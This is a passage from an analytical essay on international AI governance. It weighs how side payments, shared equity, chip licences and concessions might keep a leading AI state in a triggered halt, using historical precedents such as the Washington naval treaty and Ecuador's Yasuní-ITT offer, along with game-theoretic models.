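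Washington had its own reasons to share. It was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and it wanted a quick, visible success. It also wanted influence in developing countries, which the telephone company AT&T would probably have neglected if it had built a system for profitable routes. A global network also needed ground stations abroad, so Washington needed other governments to cooperate. These gains served the same purpose as a side payment to the leader, although no other government made one.

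Under the permanent agreements of 1973, the US share could not exceed 40%, and the American company gradually lost its role as manager. The United States had agreed in 1964 to renegotiate because it wanted a fast start and expected its technological lead to shrink. A triggered agreement is likely to face the opposite situation, since the lead may grow just when the serious obligations begin. Forethought recognises that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance is increasing.

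The Soviet Union was not a member of Intelsat and set up a small rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intelsat is therefore a precedent for sharing with allies to outdo a rival, and gives little guidance on how to reward a rival for restraint. Satellite communications were also easier to share because armed forces kept their most sensitive communications on separate systems. Advanced AI would be much harder to divide into shared civilian and secret military parts.

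Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the model into a draft treaty. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries important to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would build AGI together and ban the largest training runs elsewhere. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%.

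Votes are proportional to equity, so the United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, need two thirds of the votes and, in the main proposal, the agreement of two thirds of the founders. If all the equity carried votes, the United States and the other founders would together have 67%, just enough to meet the voting threshold. But companies that buy equity get no vote. If companies bought the entire 23% and the remaining votes were counted in proportion, the United States would have 67.5% by itself. Only the need for the founders' agreement would then stop it from making major decisions alone, and the draft treaty in the appendix omits that requirement.

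This scheme does include incentives for the leading state to join. The United States would share the cost of enormous training runs, attract foreign researchers and get first claim on advanced chips. If it refused, the chip-making countries could threaten to withhold equipment or supply China instead. Forethought thinks such threats might not need to be very credible, since the United States would give up so little by joining. To guard against the United States defecting later, the leaders of every founding country could shut down the project's data centres, and each founder would hold an encrypted part of the model weights. Unlocking the weights would take six of the nine founders. These safeguards are stronger than a written promise, although half of the data centres would still be in the United States and the companies that built the first model would know how to build another.

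China could join later, and Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make this easier. If China stayed outside but stopped training the largest models, it would receive limited model access, permission to trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI against its sovereignty, and a share of the 10% of equity. Half of that 10% is divided equally among countries and half by population, so China would get roughly 0.9% of the equity if every country qualified. Members would decide whether China remained in good standing, by a vote in which the United States has a veto. The offer gives the leading state plenty of reason to join, but China's share as a non-member would be small and revocable.

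The project would also fund training runs three or ten times larger than would happen otherwise, to get far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. This is a version of the shared lead in which allies receive most of the share, and it would be of little use as a paid halt.

### MAGIC: a monopoly that pays its members equally

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a single secure facility with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Members would prohibit training runs above a set computation limit everywhere else. The facility would start with AI for specific scientific tasks, such as finding medical treatments, and members would share the results equitably. If the facility later built safe general systems, members would share the economic gains as well.

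Discoveries are convenient to share. The paper points out that giving a result to one more country costs almost nothing and that a published cure is hard to take back. By the table's criteria, such a cure is also easy to verify and useful even to a state that has lost the race, and it has little effect on military power. But a medical discovery may not be enough to persuade a government to give up a technology it thinks will decide wars.

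Hausenloy and colleagues call membership "a core incentive for states", but their explanation mainly concerns states that would otherwise be "sidelined in a technology race". For such a state, an equal share is far better than what it could expect on its own. A leading state could expect more on its own than from an equal share. To join, it would have to close down its own advanced projects, place its future research in a common facility and accept the same treatment as countries that contributed much less, and it would gain mostly safety in return. The paper suggests that the United States and China could champion the consortium, but it leaves political feasibility aside and proposes no extra payment to the leader for giving up more.

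### Selling shares in the leading company

Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes sharing the gains from AGI through ownership. In one version, a single American company develops AGI and sells shares to private investors around the world and to foreign governments' investment funds. The US government regulates the company but does not run it. Bostrom argues that this would be more practical than an international agency if AGI is close, because it uses companies, stock markets and property law that already exist.

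Shares can separate profit from control. In Bostrom's example, one class of shares carries one vote per share and another carries ten. If foreigners own 60% of the company through the first class and Americans own 40% through the second, foreigners receive 60% of the dividends but have only 13% of the votes. This looks like benefit-sharing with very little power-sharing. Dividends are also easy to check, at least while the company publishes honest accounts. But the company and its assets are in the United States, so the US government could freeze a Chinese fund's shares, and it would have little to fear from doing so if the United States were decisively stronger.

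A reader commenting on *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* worries about early investors who already hold large blocks of shares. The reader would accept the model only if regulators made the company spend most of the investment on safety research, and if existing holdings were diluted heavily enough to keep voting rights from staying with a few people.

Foreign ownership benefits A's government because investors abroad supply capital and gain an interest in the company's success. That interest may also persuade B to accept A's lead, but it would make B less willing to enforce a halt. If B's investment fund owned a tenth of the company, a ceiling on training runs would reduce the value of B's own holding. So shares could support a shared lead before the trigger and then make it harder to switch to a halt when the danger became clear.

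### Treaties that halt or restrict development

Draft treaties on AI safety ask for the most restraint, but their clauses on sharing benefits are thin. Article VII of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) commits the parties only to collaborate "in good-faith" on effective measures to distribute the potential benefits of safe AI around the world. It sets no amount, recipient or date, so no state could use it to calculate whether staying in the treaty was worth more than leaving.

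*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban large training runs and some AI research, possibly for decades. Other states that joined could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and might face sanctions. Both the benefits and the penalties are aimed at countries that need something from the coalition.

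Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the agreement's drawbacks for the leading state. They argue that a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate world leaders anyway. Whether it is depends on how a government values extinction. In Aarne and Petrie's model, which sets the value of catastrophe at 0, a 10% risk does not keep the leading state in an agreement if U is 2 and its chance of winning is 0.8. The same risk does keep it in if its government values catastrophe at −4.4 or lower. The agreement therefore relies on persuasion where a side payment might otherwise be needed. China, the state that is behind, gets an equal place on the council that runs the agreement, which is a substantial form of power-sharing.

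Scher and colleagues also oppose waiting for a trigger. If an AI that can automate much of AI research already exists, a treaty has to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which requires far more intrusive inspection. The leader would probably also require a larger payment, because it would have to give up the use of something it already owned.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that is closer in form to a triggered agreement. Developers of models above a training-compute threshold would undergo audits, and a network of government AI safety institutes could have development paused if the risks were unacceptable. The obligation to stop is therefore conditional, but it depends on a particular model's risks rather than on how much research AI has taken over.

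Scholefield and colleagues say that sharing AI resources and technologies could attract states "not at the forefront of AI development". They also discuss joint research and trade, including a proposal for states that meet international standards to restrict trade in AI products with states that do not. This is the only incentive in their review that could put much pressure on a leading state, because it would lose customers for its AI if it left the agreement. However, the restriction is more like a sanction than a payment, and it would work only if the leader needed those markets. They conclude that benefit-sharing and trade are the most promising incentives, but the provisions they recommend include neither. Under those provisions, a leading state would accept audits and possible pauses without receiving anything specific in return.

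### Development programmes and competition for partners

The Oxford *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, December 2025) is the most developed recent scheme for poorer countries. It combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer and training, and measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. It defines benefit-sharing as a fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". It focuses on the Global Majority, the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and elsewhere where most people live.

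The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) recommends shared public infrastructure with open models, multilingual datasets and credits for computing power, with India's national supercomputers as a possible first hub. It also suggests patent pools like those that widened access to medicines, and a review of AI's harms and benefits in developing countries. Rich and poor countries could agree to all of this without changing the race between the two leading states.

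Governments' own programmes are also aimed mainly at developing countries. UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact of 2024 to hold a dialogue on AI governance, which Dennis and colleagues suggest as a place to negotiate benefit-sharing. China made "shared benefits" a principle of its Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and promised to support AI infrastructure in low- and middle-income countries. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025, is also meant to help developing countries build AI capacity. Through a partnership announced in 2024, the United States pledged $100 million for training and access in developing countries, which is very little compared with the cost of competing at the frontier.

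*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) would go further and allow "controlled cross-border flows" of computing power, algorithms, data and applications, so that developing countries could catch up faster. The controls would have to be strict to keep these flows from helping a lagging state to race.

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, doubt that benefit-sharing programmes will change who holds power. They compare them to foreign aid, which the United States and China use to compete for influence, and note that both governments restrict sharing because they treat AI as a national security matter. They cite as evidence earlier promises about space and global health that left poorer countries with little. Their criticism is about fairness, but it also matters for a triggered agreement, because a programme that rewards third countries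 for helping to keep chips from China strengthens one side of the race and gives China reason to respond with its own.

Third countries can still affect whether an agreement works. They could refuse to host secret data centres, and their contributions could make a deal possible where A and B have too little to offer each other, as calculated in the previous section. But these programmes send money and technology to third countries. A scheme that used third countries' contributions to keep the leading state in the agreement would need at least some of the richer countries to give money or technology rather than receive it.

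### Chip licences as a bargaining good

American chip exports to China, which Washington controls through export licences, are the closest real test of AI access as a bargaining good.

In April 2025, the US government told the chip designer Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, which the company had weakened to comply with earlier export controls. In July, the government said it would grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, which China had been withholding from American manufacturers. The United States therefore got magnets in return for access to chips, but China accepted no limit on its AI development.

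The next steps made the licences look less like a payment. In August 2025, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales. In December, President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government. Under these terms, Chinese firms pay full price. Permission to buy can still be a concession, since they could not otherwise buy the chips, but its value to China is only the difference between what a chip is worth to the buyer and its price.

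Although Nvidia's H20 chip was on offer, Chinese regulators summoned the company over alleged security risks in the chip and discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. They may have been bargaining, or protecting demand for Chinese chips. Either motive would reduce what A could get in return for access. A government also has good reason to accept worse chips of its own if it expects its supplier to change policy, and the United States changed its chip controls several times.

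The restrictions of November 2026 also covered chips rented abroad. Rentals are safer for the United States than shipments to China, because it can have the service cut off but cannot take back a delivered chip. Its decision to restrict rentals anyway suggests that it worries about what China can do with the computing power before the service is cut off. Each shipment permanently transfers a small amount of power to China, but China cannot count on future shipments because the licence can be revoked.

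Chip sales also change the payment A would need at the trigger. Suppose exports reduced A's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.7, with U at 2 and p at 0.1. The smallest payment that would keep A in a halt falls from 0.44 to 0.26, because A has less of a lead to give up. But A's expected payoff from a race also falls by 0.18, and A loses that whether or not the halt begins. Its government would therefore want something in return for selling the chips, and so far it has asked for magnets and a share of the revenue.

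## Paying the leading state to hold back

The argument for paying the leading state to hold back assumes that other states gain when it does, that they have something it wants, that they can agree on who pays, and that the payment reaches the people who decide whether the leader complies. A deal can fail if any of these assumptions is false, even where the earlier calculation leaves room for a payment. The argument applies mainly to a paid halt.

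### What the leader's restraint is worth to others

With the earlier values (U = 2, p = 0.1) and A's chance of winning at 0.8, A's restraint is worth 0.64 to B. Countries that aren't racing also gain from it, since they share the risk of a catastrophe and have no chance of the prize. If a race has a 10% chance of ruining everyone, a country with nothing else at stake should be willing to pay up to about a tenth of what it has to prevent the race.

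But some countries have reasons to oppose a halt. An ally that depends on A's army may want A to win, especially if a halt would let B catch up. Countries that hope for new medicines from AI would have to wait longer for them. A deal can work without these countries' money, since only states that gain from it need to pay, but then most of the payers are A's rivals and states in neither camp. A's allies would contribute only if they feared uncontrolled AI more than they feared B.

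B might also pay for restraint that A would have shown anyway, because a leader that fears catastrophe enough complies without payment, and B cannot see what A's government privately believes. Even if B pays 0.44 to a leader that would have stopped for nothing, B keeps 0.56, which is more than the 0.36 it could expect from a race. B would do better still by waiting to see whether A stops on its own, and the temptation to wait is a serious problem.

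### What weaker states can offer

A leading state is rich and expects AI to make it richer, so money from poorer states may mean little to it. Those states do better to offer things it cannot make for itself.

As one form of side payment, B and other countries could open their markets to A's AI products, or promise not to tax or ban them. This would directly benefit A's technology companies, which would otherwise have good reason to oppose a halt. However, if A's models are much better than anyone else's, many customers in those countries would buy them even without a treaty.

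Critical minerals have already influenced American policy on AI chips, when Washington linked its reversal on the H20 to Chinese rare-earth magnets. A secure supply is valuable to A only until A has built its own mines and refineries, which may take years. A promise to supply minerals is also hard to tell apart from a threat to withhold them, and a government that feels threatened may spend the money on mines instead of accepting the deal.

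B could also recognise A's right to a larger share. The treaty might let A keep more chips than B, or train somewhat larger models. In the model, a treaty that gives A 1.44 and B 0.56 is worth as much to each as an equal treaty with a payment of 0.44 from B to A. The unequal treaty is more practical in one respect, because A holds its extra share itself and does not rely on B to keep paying. But a higher ceiling for A leaves more of the danger in place, and B's public has to accept an inferior position in writing.

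Finally, B could make security concessions, such as ending an alliance, withdrawing missiles or settling a territorial dispute. These appeal to A's defence officials, who may care little about tariffs. Some might matter less to B than to A, which would widen the range of deals both could accept. Others would harm a third country that has no part in the negotiations.

### The Washington naval agreements

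The United States made a bargain of roughly this kind at the Washington Conference of 1921–22. Although its fleet was not the largest at the time, it had the money and the shipyards to build more battleships than anyone else, and it agreed to limits. The Japanese delegation put the existing strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan at 147 to 100 to 70.5, according to the article on the conference in 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War.

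Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the conference by proposing that all three navies stop building capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) for ten years. The United States would scrap 15 old battleships and 15 capital ships under construction, on which it had already spent $330 million. The resulting Five-Power Treaty set tonnage limits in the ratio 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, with smaller allowances for France and Italy.

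*Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference* (Costlow, 2022) attributes the agreement largely to fear of American shipbuilding capacity. Japan's navy considered 70% of American strength the minimum it could accept. When the Americans insisted on 60%, naval leaders in Tokyo replied that Japan could not win a building race and that the conference must not fail. Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's chief delegate, thought a limit would help Japan by constraining a much stronger rival. Japan, the lagging state, made concessions to secure the leader's restraint because it saw that it would benefit.

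The leader, the United States, received several concessions in return. Britain accepted parity in capital ships, although it had the larger fleet. The alliance between Britain and Japan, which might have obliged Britain to fight on Japan's side in a war with the United States, gave way to a Four-Power Treaty that required only consultation. Nine states agreed to equal commercial opportunity in China, a long-standing American aim. Japan agreed to return Shandong to China and to withdraw its troops from Siberia. No money changed hands, and the most valuable concession was the end of the alliance, which the United States could not have achieved by building more ships.

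Britain may not have lost much by the concession. *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) described Britain as coming to Washington hoping to widen the alliance to include the United States, and the Four-Power Treaty gave it a weak version of that. The United States therefore probably gained more from the concession than Britain lost.

Japan also received compensation for accepting the lower ratio. Katō secured Article XIX, under which the United States, Britain and Japan promised not to fortify most of their Pacific islands any further. American naval officers worried that this would leave the Philippines and Guam exposed. So in the clearest example of compensation at Washington, the stronger builder compensated the weaker one. American negotiators wanted Japan to accept an unequal limit, and the weaker party to such a limit has to be offered something too.

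The United States may not have given up much. Costlow notes that Congress already wanted to cut naval spending, as did the British and Japanese governments, and he concludes that the treaty mostly confirmed decisions that politicians had made at home. President Warren Harding nevertheless intended to tell the other powers that the United States would race them to build ships if they refused to agree. Britain and Japan couldn't be sure that Congress would refuse to fund the ships, so they made concessions in return for restraint that they might have got anyway. A leading state with half-built ships can therefore win concessions by threatening to finish them, even if its legislature might not let it do so.

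The capital-ship limits held for over a decade, but they pushed Japan and Britain to compete in building cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. Japanese hardliners used the country's lower ratio as a grievance against the governments that had accepted it. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave, and its ambassador explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that his government wanted to end the ratio system. Secretary of State Hull expressed regret in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* (1934) but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew. The treaty ended on 31 December 1936.

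The United States, the leader, stayed in the treaty when another state walked out. It had often built less than the treaty allowed, partly because Congress expected further limits to make new ships a waste of money. Costlow, a former Pentagon official who is generally wary of arms control, blames this restraint for giving Japan an opening to attack in 1941. That attributes a lot to one treaty, since Congress had other reasons not to build. But it suggests a risk for a paid halt. The capacity that made others willing to pay can waste away during the halt, leaving the leader's government with less to bargain with when the other side leaves.

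The naval powers could also count each other's battleships, and a battleship took years to build. A secret training run would be harder to detect and quicker to complete.

### Ecuador's offer to leave oil in the ground

Ecuador's appeal to the whole world for money to leave oil in the ground fared much worse than the talks at Washington, where two rivals had strong reasons of their own to make concessions. In 2007, under the Yasuní-ITT Initiative, named after the three oil fields concerned, Ecuador offered to leave about 846 million barrels under Yasuní National Park, one of the most biodiverse places on Earth, if other countries paid it $3.6 billion. According to Americas Quarterly, this was half the $7.2 billion in revenue Ecuador expected to lose. The United Nations Development Programme set up a trust fund in August 2010 to receive the money, and Ecuador allowed thirteen years from 2011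 to collect it.

President Rafael Correa ended the offer in August 2013. Ecuador had received $13.3 million, or 0.37% of the target, according to *Ecuador dumps Amazon nature for oil scheme* (2013). Pledges came to another $116 million, about 3% of the target. Correa told the country that the world had failed it, and asked the National Assembly to allow drilling.

The price was probably not the main obstacle. Ecuador said that leaving the oil in place would avoid 400 million tons of carbon dioxide, so its asking price worked out at $9 a ton. Norway was willing to pay Guyana $5 a ton for avoided deforestation in a contract from the same period. The gap is too small to explain why one scheme found a buyer and the other got almost nothing. Guyana had a single payer, Norway, which could not leave the bill to others and paid for results against an agreed baseline. Ecuador asked everyone, so each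 government could hope that others would pay. It also wanted money in return for a promise about the indefinite future, which a later Ecuadorian government could break.

Critics also objected to the principle, calling the offer akin to ecological blackmail, according to WGBH's *As Conservation Plan Fails, Ecuador OKs Amazon Oil Drilling Plan* (2016). Correa answered that Ecuador wanted "co-responsibility" for a shared climate problem, not charity (PBS, 2013). Ramón Sánchez (2025) argues in *The Yasuní‑ITT Initiative* that fear of setting a precedent contributed to the failure, because a successful scheme would have challenged how the world economy divides gains between rich and poor countries. His interpretation is more sweeping than a missed fundraising target requires, but a simpler worry about precedent would have been reasonable, since many countries have oil under forests.

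Both complaints would be stronger against a leading AI state. Ecuador was a fairly poor country giving up income, whereas A would be a rich country asking for money not to endanger everyone. Many governments would say that A owes them a halt. They may be right, but that wouldn't make A comply, and without a treaty A has no clear legal duty to stop. The treaty could address the worry about precedent by limiting payment to states whose programmes were at the frontier when it was signed, so that no state could start a programme in order to be paid for stopping it.

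### Why buyers wait and owners prepare

Two months before Correa gave up, *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (Harstad 2013) offered an economic explanation for such failures. In its model, an owner might use up a resource, such as a forest, and a buyer wants it left alone. Unlike a car buyer, who has to pay to enjoy the car, this buyer already enjoys the forest as long as it stands, and pays only to stop the owner from cutting it down.

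In each period, the buyer decides whether to buy, and if the buyer doesn't, the owner decides whether to cut. If strategies don't depend on the date, the only stable outcome is one in which both act at random, so the buyer sometimes pays and the owner sometimes cuts. If the owner were sure that the buyer would pay soon, the owner would leave the forest standing and wait, and the buyer would then have no need to pay. An owner who expected never to be paid would cut at once, but a buyer who foresaw this would hurry to pay.

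Let C be what cutting is worth to the owner, E what the loss of the forest costs the buyer, R the price, and d the value today of one unit received next period. If the buyer gains nothing from ownership as such, Harstad's formulas become:

- chance that the buyer pays in a given period = C(1−d) / [d(R−C)]
- chance that the owner cuts, if the buyer has not paid = R(1−d) / (E−dR)

With invented values of C = 1, E = 3, R = 2 and d = 0.9, the buyer has an 11% chance of paying in each period, and if it doesn't pay, the owner has a 17% chance of cutting. The forest ultimately survives only 43% of the time, although it is worth three times as much to the buyer standing as to the owner felled. A government that threatens to use its resource must sometimes do so, or nobody would pay. If the forest is divisible, the owner cuts some of it in every period.

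Yasuní fits this pattern reasonably well. Ecuador left the oil in the ground for six years while it asked for money, then drilled. During those six years, potential donors got what they wanted for almost nothing.

The owner's incentives are more troubling. If cutting becomes worth 1.5 instead of 1 and the price stays at 2, the buyer's chance of paying triples to 33%, and the owner's expected payoff, which is C/d in this model, rises from 1.11 to 1.67. The prospect of being paid makes building logging roads slightly more attractive than it would be with no buyer, even though the owner may never use them. The owner gains nothing from making the forest more valuable to the buyer.

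Data centres, power stations and automated research tools are a leading AI state's equivalent of logging roads. A can build them all before the trigger, and each increases what A would gain from a race, which raises the smallest payment it will accept. A might therefore speed up its programme even if it expects to halt. This would do more harm than building unused logging roads, which leave the forest standing, because a faster AI programme brings the trigger closer and may itself be dangerous.

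The payment has to grow with A's lead, as found earlier, but a payment that does so also rewards A for widening that lead. Norway's contract with Guyana, which measured deforestation against an estimated and partly negotiated baseline, suggests a compromise. The parties could likewise forecast A's lead when they sign the treaty, tie the payment to that forecast, and pay nothing for any lead above it. This would protect the payers against deliberate acceleration, but if the lead did exceed the forecast, A would again be tempted to leave.

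Harstad shows that a forest owner who also values the standing forest ends up with a lower payoff, because the buyer doubts that such an owner will cut it and is in less of a hurry to pay. So if A wants compensation, it has a reason to play down its own worries about losing control of AI. That would be a bad side effect, because those worries can lead a state to hold back without being paid.

Threatening to boycott A's products might not help either. In Harstad's model, a boycott that makes cutting less profitable hurts the owner, but it helps the buyer only if it brings down the price.

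The delay may be less severe with AI. Harstad's buyer is content with the present, while B loses something by waiting because A's lead keeps growing. Harstad's result also depends on the buyer being free to avoid the owner. If the two had to negotiate, they would agree at once. A triggered agreement could have the same effect if it committed the payers in advance to a sum due at the trigger, since they could no longer wait to see whether A would stop for free. But they would have to sign while the danger still seemed remote, when governments are least inclined to promise large sums.

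Harstad also compares buying a resource with renting it. Renting suits a resource that would be expensive for the buyer to guard, such as a forest abroad, but the risk that it will be cut returns whenever a lease ends. A halt in AI training is mostly a lease, because B cannot take possession of A's ability to train. The scrapped battleships were closer to a sale, because once the United States had broken them up, it could no longer threaten to finish building them. The AI equivalent would be to destroy chips or move them out of A's control, for which A would surely want a higher price. If that is not possible, longer leases would make the risk return less often.

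#### When many states could pay

In the version of Harstad's model where all potential buyers behave alike, having more of them makes the outcome worse, because each hopes that another will pay. The chance that somebody pays in a given period stays the same, but the owner cuts faster. With the first set of values above, going from one buyer to ten makes the owner cut 1.9 times as fast. Harstad adds that this arrangement is unstable and that a single buyer would probably end up paying alone. In AI, that buyer would most likely be B, which has the most to lose from A's victory.

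B may not be able to afford the payment alone. In the earlier case, outsiders have to contribute 0.7. Suppose ten countries would each lose 0.2 from a race and are each asked for 0.07. Each gains from the deal, but would gain more if the other nine paid and it didn't. One remedy is to make the pledges conditional, so that none is due unless all ten sign. A country that refuses then blocks the deal and ends up 0.13 worse off than if it had signed, so it should sign.

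The remedy works only if the others would really let the deal collapse. If one country dropped out, the remaining nine could cover its share for less than 0.008 each, and it would be in their interest to do so. Every country knows this beforehand, so each is tempted to drop out. Yasuní also had a minimum, $100 million by 2011, but reaching it would have covered less than 3% of the bill. A small group has better prospects if losing any member would ruin the deal, as in the four-party fur seal convention of 1911. For AI, that would mean B and perhaps three or four rich countries paying fixed shares, without asking the rest of the world to contribute.

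### The domestic price of arms control

Even if the payers agree and A's government accepts, the deal may still need support from others within A. In the United States, a formal treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate, and presidents have often had to make concessions to win them.

*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) uses a model of three politicians to explain why a president buys support for an arms treaty. The president and a legislator who specialises in defence know whether the foreign state can be trusted, but the senator whose vote decides the outcome does not. If the president is a dove, who would like to cut weapons whatever the other side does, the senator learns little from the president's support. The specialist's endorsement is more informative, because specialists tend to be hawks. So the president buys it, usually with extra military spending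 in areas that the treaty doesn't cover.

An endorsement still carries information after somebody has paid for it, because a hawk would charge much more to endorse a dangerous treaty than a safe one. A modest price therefore reassures other senators, provided they know what it was.

The history broadly supports the model. Richard Nixon, a Republican with a hawkish reputation, got the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty through the Senate by 88 votes to 2 in 1972. His administration agreed to fund a new submarine and a bomber to satisfy the military, but Henry Kissinger later said it had meant to do so anyway. Jimmy Carter had a harder time with the second strategic arms treaty, SALT II, in 1979. He had requested a 3% real increase in military spending, but Senator Sam Nunn, a hawkish Democrat whom others trusted on defence, asked for at least 4 to 5%. Carter eventually announced about 4%. Ratification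 still seemed possible until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, after which no concession on spending was enough to secure it.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which the Senate approved 80 to 19, came with safeguards that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had requested. The United States would keep testing underground, maintain its weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests and improve its ability to detect other countries' tests. These commitments made it easier for hawks to vote for the treaty and kept the arms programme going where the treaty allowed it.

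New START, the nuclear treaty that Barack Obama signed with Russia in 2010, had the most visible price. Obama promised $80 billion to modernise the nuclear arsenal when he submitted the treaty, and added $4.1 billion after Republicans made gains in the midterm elections, for a total of about $85 billion over ten years. Jon Kyl, the senator he was mainly trying to persuade, withdrew his support anyway. Obama kept the offer open and won over Senator Bob Corker, and the Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26. A fairly similar treaty under George W. Bush had passed unanimously seven years earlier with hardly any concessions.

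The $85 billion probably overstates what the votes cost, since Obama accepted that some modernisation was necessary. Relations with Russia had also worsened since Bush's treaty, and Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot separate sincere doubts about a treaty from a wish to deny a president a victory. Still, it is clear enough that a limit on one kind of weapon led to more spending on others.

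Senators would probably want similar commitments before approving an AI halt. They might demand more money for military uses of existing models, better intelligence on B's programme, and data centres kept ready to restart training at short notice. The data centres would make A less afraid of being cheated, but they would also let A end the halt within weeks. Moscow does not seem to have objected to the spending that Carter and Obama promised, but B might object more to the data centres, because they would help A break the limit that B is paying for.

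None of the money in these cases came from abroad, and the Senate's defence specialists have not wanted the things B can most easily offer. Kreps and colleagues note that a specialist who accepted a concession unrelated to defence would look bought and convince nobody. Cheaper minerals or lower tariffs are therefore unlikely to win over a senator like Nunn, and a direct payment from a rival would cause a scandal. Security concessions have a better chance. Money from B could also help indirectly if A's government used it to free up funds for its own defence package, although opponents would no doubt notice where it came from.

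The concessions needed to get the leading state to hold back may depend as much on who is president as on the treaty. A president known for opposing limits on AI would be less likely to ask for a halt, but would be more credible asking for one than a president who had always wanted it, and could probably get it through the Senate with fewer concessions.

### What a halt would cost AI companies

Arms control treaties don't affect most companies, and Kreps and colleagues give this as one reason their argument may not extend to other subjects. Trade agreements attract many more lobbyists, each of whom may need a concession. A halt in AI training would resemble a trade agreement because some of the most valuable companies in A would lose their main plan for growth. These companies also know more about the technology than most of the officials who would regulate them.

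The sums in AI are much larger than those in the earlier cases. OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, by Benjamin Todd's count in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. At that rate, the two companies take in the $3.6 billion Ecuador asked for in about 13 days, and a year's worth of the New START modernisation money in about a month.

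But a halt would not take away these revenues. Under a ceiling on training runs, companies could still sell access to models they have already trained, improve the products built on them, and train new models below the ceiling. Customers who use a model to write software or answer calls could continue to do so. A company would also save the cost of the larger runs it had planned.

Suppose A's companies earn $100 billion a year, spend $40 billion of it on developing larger models, and expect to earn $200 billion next year if development continues. Under the halt, their revenue stays at $100 billion, so they lose $100 billion in expected sales. But they save up to $40 billion in development costs, plus whatever they would have spent serving the extra customers. If they save all of the development costs, their loss that year is at most about $60 billion, and their current profits might rise.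 A treaty that also restricted how companies run existing models would cost them much more.

Investors would still object, since they paid prices that assume the companies will grow. Chip designers and data-centre builders would object too, because they depend on orders for the next generation of models and would get no share of the savings. Compensating only the companies that train models would leave these groups with a reason to lobby against the treaty. A's government could win some of them over with contracts for computing power to run existing models. B could help by opening its market to A's current AI products, which would increase sales without anyone training a larger model.

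The companies' losses would also grow over time. In the first year of a halt, A's companies still have the best models and can charge more for them. As B's companies train models up to the same ceiling, customers gain a choice and prices fall. A's companies would then need more compensation each year, while B would have less and less reason to pay it.

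## Giving laggards a share: money compared with knowledge

In a shared lead, the leader (A) rewards the laggard (B) for holding back, either with money or with some of what A's researchers have learned. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, compares the two in a mathematical model. Knowledge can have an advantage over money because it keeps B close enough to restart the race, and that threat gives A a reason to keep rewarding B.

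### Old discoveries in exchange for restraint

The model has a leader and a laggard, each with a stock of AI knowledge that grows one discovery at a time. The gap is the number of discoveries that the leader has and the laggard lacks. Each period has four steps:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A state that does research has a fixed chance of making a discovery. It may also cause an accident, which harms both states equally.
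3. If a discovery takes a state's knowledge past a hidden threshold, that state has built transformative AI, a breakthrough large enough to end the race.
4. If the race goes on, the state that is ahead can give the other any number of its discoveries.

Nobody knows where the threshold lies, and every discovery at the frontier has the same chance of being the last one needed. The state that makes that last discovery wins and gains something in each later period, while the loser bears a cost. Ordinary discoveries also pay off in each period. The two states split the benefit from those they both have, and the leader keeps all the benefit from the rest.

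Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, the next one the laggard lacks, so the gap stays the same. The leader keeps back only the discovery that wins the race. The laggard gives up its chance of winning, but its knowledge grows without doing research. Both states suffer fewer accidents, because only the leader experiments and it shares only technology it has already tested.

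No court enforces the deal. If the leader makes a discovery and shares nothing, or the laggard does any research, both return to racing and never cooperate again. The leader keeps sharing because the laggard stays the same distance behind and could still overtake it. The laggard also receives its share during the race, while it can still respond to a broken promise.

The threat is probably weaker in practice. In the model, a laggard that has done no research for years is as likely to make a discovery as it was before it stopped. A real laggard would lose researchers, so to maintain the threat it would need to keep a team and computing power in reserve. The leader could mistake that reserve for preparations to cheat.

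States would also have trouble counting discoveries. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date. The date would have to be recent enough for the laggard to learn something new.

### A worked case

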